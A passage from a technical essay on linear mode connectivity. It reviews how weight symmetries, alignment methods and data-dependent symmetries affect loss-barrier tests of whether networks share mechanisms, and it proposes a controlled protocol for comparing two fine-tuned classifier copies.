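| Residual stream, with RMSNorm normalization | Rotate or reflect the whole stream |

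Theus and colleagues found that barriers often persisted when they only reordered components. With the larger set of symmetries, they found linear paths with little or no barrier between independently trained vision transformers and between GPT-2 models, which they describe as a first. One of their methods trains the alignment itself to lower the loss of the interpolated network. Another uses soft permutations, which blend several neurons and preserve the function only approximately. These methods are good for merging models, but an inexact alignment is a problem in a test of mechanism because it may change one of the networks being compared.

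Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) obtained less encouraging results at scale in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. They first worked out how the symmetries depend on the way a transformer represents word order. Rotary encoding, which many current language models use, puts a rotation between the query and key weights, and this rotation depends on the distance between two positions. The matrix U now cancels only if it commutes with that rotation, so it can only rotate and scale fixed pairs of coordinates. For a head with 64 dimensions, this reduces the number of free parameters in U from 4,096 to 64. The value and output weights keep their full symmetry.

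The orientation of the heads mattered a lot in their experiments. In small vision and text models that differed only in a retrained first attention layer, reordering the heads left the loss barrier at 62–91% of its height with no alignment. Also aligning the weights inside each head reduced it to 7–12%. When they trained the whole model from new random weights, they found linear connectivity only on small datasets, and not on ImageNet or three large text datasets, even after extensive searches over head orders and seeds.

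The two studies contradict each other less directly than they seem to. According to Tran and colleagues, the earlier method treats each head's query–key product as a unit and rewrites the normalization layers of some models, so it tests a variant of linear connectivity. They also caution that their own failures to find a connection don't prove that none exists. Nobody has a complete list of the symmetries across the layers of a deep model, and even with one, there would generally be no way to certify that an alignment is the best possible.

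A low barrier after an exact alignment therefore shows that two networks can be connected, while a high barrier shows only that this search found no alignment that connects them. The conjecture applies to networks that *cannot* be connected, and no experiment has established this for large networks. The search is larger for newer architectures such as mixture-of-experts models, which send each input to a few of many subnetworks whose order is also arbitrary. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) reports linear connectivity in many such models after matching these subnetworks.

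Richer alignment has removed some barriers between separately trained transformers, but a limited search found no study that applies it to networks known to use different mechanisms. The VGG and ResNet models of Lubana and colleagues have no attention heads, so the transformer symmetries don't affect the barriers between them. The BERT models of Juneja and colleagues do have attention heads, but they all came from one checkpoint, so their heads should still be similarly oriented.

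### Symmetries that hold only on the data

Bürgin and colleagues show that designing a network without symmetries doesn't always avoid the search. Such a design might, for instance, fix some weights at random values so that no two neurons are interchangeable. But inputs often vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. If a neuron's weight on one pixel is fixed at zero, the neuron may still get the same information from neighboring pixels. Two neurons with different fixed weights can therefore still compute the same functions on the data.

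Their account depends on how hard it is to swap neurons, which they measure by how large the weights must be for one neuron to take over another's role. If every swap is hard, separate training runs will tend to give each neuron the same role, and one can average the runs' representations without alignment. That would make the barrier test easier to interpret, but only for networks built this way.

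Symmetries of this kind also raise a difficulty for the conjecture. If every boat in the data is on water, a network can switch from relying on the hull to relying on the water without changing its outputs on that data, so the shape classifier and the background classifier are equivalent versions of one solution there. An alignment that removed every data-dependent symmetry could erase the difference the test is supposed to detect. To avoid this, alignment should use only changes that preserve the function on all inputs.

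### What a missing barrier allows

The conjecture implies nothing about whether connected networks use the same mechanisms. Barez and colleagues make this point about forked runs, in which two or more copies continue training from one checkpoint with a single factor changed. On the mechanistic reading, they write, a barrier between the resulting models suggests different mechanisms, but the absence of a barrier doesn't guarantee that the mechanisms are the same. This warning matters most for forked runs, because copies that split late usually have no barrier between them, regardless of what was changed.

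A model's behavior can change a lot along a line without a barrier. *Robust Fine-Tuning of Zero-Shot Models* (Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) gives an example using CLIP, a model that classifies images by comparing them with written descriptions. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it more accurate there but can make it less accurate on sketches and other images unlike the training photographs. The paper's method, WiSE-FT, averages the weights from before and after fine-tuning. With suitable proportions, the averaged model was more accurate on the unusual images than the fine-tuned one, without losing accuracy on ImageNet.

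Ordinary accuracy therefore stays good over part of the line while robustness changes. This shows that the loss on ordinary images is a poor guide to how the networks along a path will behave on other images. It is an imperfect counterexample to the idea that connected networks share a mechanism, because the pretrained model is considerably less accurate on ImageNet, and so isn't a minimizer for that dataset, and because a difference in robustness is a matter of degree. Similarly, on the line between two of the heuristic BERT models, the loss on HANS falls in the middle, with no barrier on ordinary examples.

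The training method can also keep barriers low. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few directions. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) measured barriers between language models fine-tuned with LoRA. The barriers grew with training but stayed below 0.35 even for heavily overfitted models, which the paper attributes to the restriction. A low barrier between two LoRA models may therefore reflect the limits on how their weights could change rather than what they learned.

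Some barriers disappear under a stricter definition. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* counts a barrier only if the loss rises above the higher of the two endpoint losses, whereas the usual definition measures the rise above their weighted average. Suppose the endpoint losses are 0.10 and 0.30, and the loss a quarter of the way from the first to the second is 0.29. The stricter definition finds no barrier there, but the weighted average is 0.15, so the usual definition gives a barrier of 0.14.

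*Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2025) measured curvature, or how sharply the loss rises around a point, along low-loss lines between image classifiers. The paper argues that regions of higher curvature can act as entropic barriers, confining training even where the loss is low, and that these barriers become relatively more important late in training. Curvature measurements alone can't show whether the regions they separate contain different mechanisms.

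### Stricter tests

The most direct improvement is to measure the loss along the line on counterfactual datasets, but this adds little to comparing the two networks on those datasets without interpolating. If the background classifier is at one end and the shape classifier at the other, the loss on images with new backgrounds will fall along the way, even if the loss on ordinary images stays flat. The losses at the two ends already show this difference. The intermediate points show only where the change happens and whether some mixture is better than both ends. Connectivity would be most useful for finding a difference that nobody had thought to test, and for that it has to work on ordinary data.

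Layerwise connectivity tests are used to find where in a network averaging fails. In *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity*, Adilova, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) averaged one layer, or a group of layers, at a time and left the rest of the network unchanged. They found no barriers for single layers, even between networks that had a barrier when all layers were averaged. A single-layer test will therefore rarely distinguish two mechanisms. Averaging larger and larger groups can show which layers together produce the barrier, but not what those layers compute.

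A stricter condition concerns the activations. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Going Beyond Linear Mode Connectivity*, define layerwise linear feature connectivity. If h_ℓ(θ) is the list of activations in layer ℓ, the condition is that on every input

h_ℓ((1−t)θ₁ + tθ₂) ≈ c[(1−t)h_ℓ(θ₁) + t h_ℓ(θ₂)],

where c is a scale factor. In other words, averaging the weights has the same effect as averaging the activations. They found that this held in nearly all layers of the linearly connected networks they examined. It explains why averaging works, but it doesn't require the two sets of activations to be alike. The wide networks in which each uses neurons that the other leaves idle satisfy it exactly, despite their different mechanisms.

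To find out whether the activations are alike, one has to compare them directly. A common measure is centered kernel alignment. Feed the same inputs to both networks, record the activations of one layer in matrices X and Y with a row for each input, and subtract each column's mean. The similarity is

‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. It is 1 if the activations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, so there is no need to match neurons.

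The choice of inputs also matters. If boats and water always appear together in the data, a neuron that detects hulls and a neuron that detects water will respond to the same photographs, and a measure based on those photographs will not distinguish them. Adding photographs of boats in parking lots would reveal the difference between them.

Barez and colleagues discuss another problem with comparing individual features, for checkpoints from a single training run. The same information can lie along different directions at different checkpoints, so a classifier trained to read a feature at one checkpoint works less well at another. This gradual drift can produce false positives when researchers look for differences between models. The components that carry out an algorithm can also change while the algorithm stays the same. A difference in features, like a loss barrier, is therefore a reason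 to investigate further.

| Test | What it can detect | What it needs | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss on ordinary data | Weights that don't average well | Alignment | Missed symmetries, shrunken activations |
| Loss on counterfactual data | Reliance on a known attribute | A dataset for each attribute | Attributes missing from the list |
| Layerwise connectivity | Layers that cause the barrier | Alignment, many evaluations | Single layers rarely show a barrier |
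| Linear feature connectivity | Layers where features don't average | Alignment, activations | Unrelated features can pass |
| Direct feature comparison | Different internal representations | Varied inputs, activations | Drift, or cues that coincide in the data |

### A protocol for two fine-tuned copies

Suppose an evaluator has closely studied copy A of a boat-and-car classifier and wants to know whether the findings apply to copy B. Both copies come from the same pretrained model.

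1. **Prepare the evaluation sets.** Use ordinary test photographs, the same photographs with new backgrounds, and the same backgrounds with the other kind of object. Include changes to several attributes at once, since two cues can substitute for each other. Decide in advance how large a difference will count.

2. **Train the controls.** Fine-tune five models with A's training method and five with B's, changing only the seed. This gives ten pairs within each group and 25 pairs across the groups. The pairs within a group show how high barriers become when only the seed differs. Keep the optimizer and the length of training the same where possible. Zhang and colleagues construct a narrow network for which two common optimizers, AdamW and Muon, reach zero-loss solutions that no zero-loss path connects. If A and B really differ in one of these respects, train extra controls that differ only in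 that respect.

3. **Train a pair that is known to differ.** Fine-tune one model on photographs in which the background always matches the label, and another on photographs with random backgrounds. Confirm the difference on the evaluation sets. If this pair has no barrier, the test can't detect that difference in this architecture, and a missing barrier between A and B is uninformative.

4. **Check the alignment.** Reorder the neurons of a copy of A and, if it has attention heads, transform their weights in ways that preserve the function. The barrier between A and this disguised copy should vanish after alignment. If it doesn't, the alignment method is too weak. Success doesn't guarantee that the method will find the best match between A and B, which is a harder problem.

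5. **Compare A and B on every evaluation set.** Do this before interpolating. A difference on a counterfactual set that is clearly larger than the differences between seeds already settles the behavioral question.

6. **Measure the line.** Evaluate at 25 or so evenly spaced points and subtract the weighted average of the losses at the ends. Start with the weights as they are, since copies of one model usually need no alignment. Repeat after exact alignment, then with rescaled activations, and report all three results. Kwok and colleagues treat barriers below a noise threshold as zero, and here the pairs within each group from step 2 can set that threshold.

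The table gives the conclusion that each combination allows, provided the controls worked.

| A and B on the evaluation sets | Barrier between A and B | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Differ | Higher than between seeds | They rely on different attributes. The barrier fits this but may have another cause. |
| Differ | None | They rely on different attributes, and their weights average harmlessly. |
| Agree | Higher than between seeds | Something differs that the evaluation sets may have missed. |
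| Agree | Similar to that between seeds | The barrier is no evidence of a difference in mechanism. |
| Agree | None | The tests found no difference, but the copies may still compute differently. |

Connectivity gives the evaluator something new to investigate only when the copies agree on the evaluation sets but have an unusually high barrier. The evaluator would then find the layers responsible, compare their features on varied inputs, and look for photographs on which A and B disagree. These might suggest an attribute missing from the list, such as the lighting or a watermark.

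Interventions inside the networks give better evidence than any barrier that the copies compute the same way. The evaluator can run both copies on the same photograph, replace B's activations in one layer with A's, and check whether B's answer changes. This is practical for copies of one model because their features probably still lie in similar directions. The photographs should include counterfactual ones, and the replacement activations should sometimes come from a different photograph, to check that B's later layers respond to them as A's do. If B's answers match A's in all these cases and at several layers, the findings about A are much more likely to hold for B.
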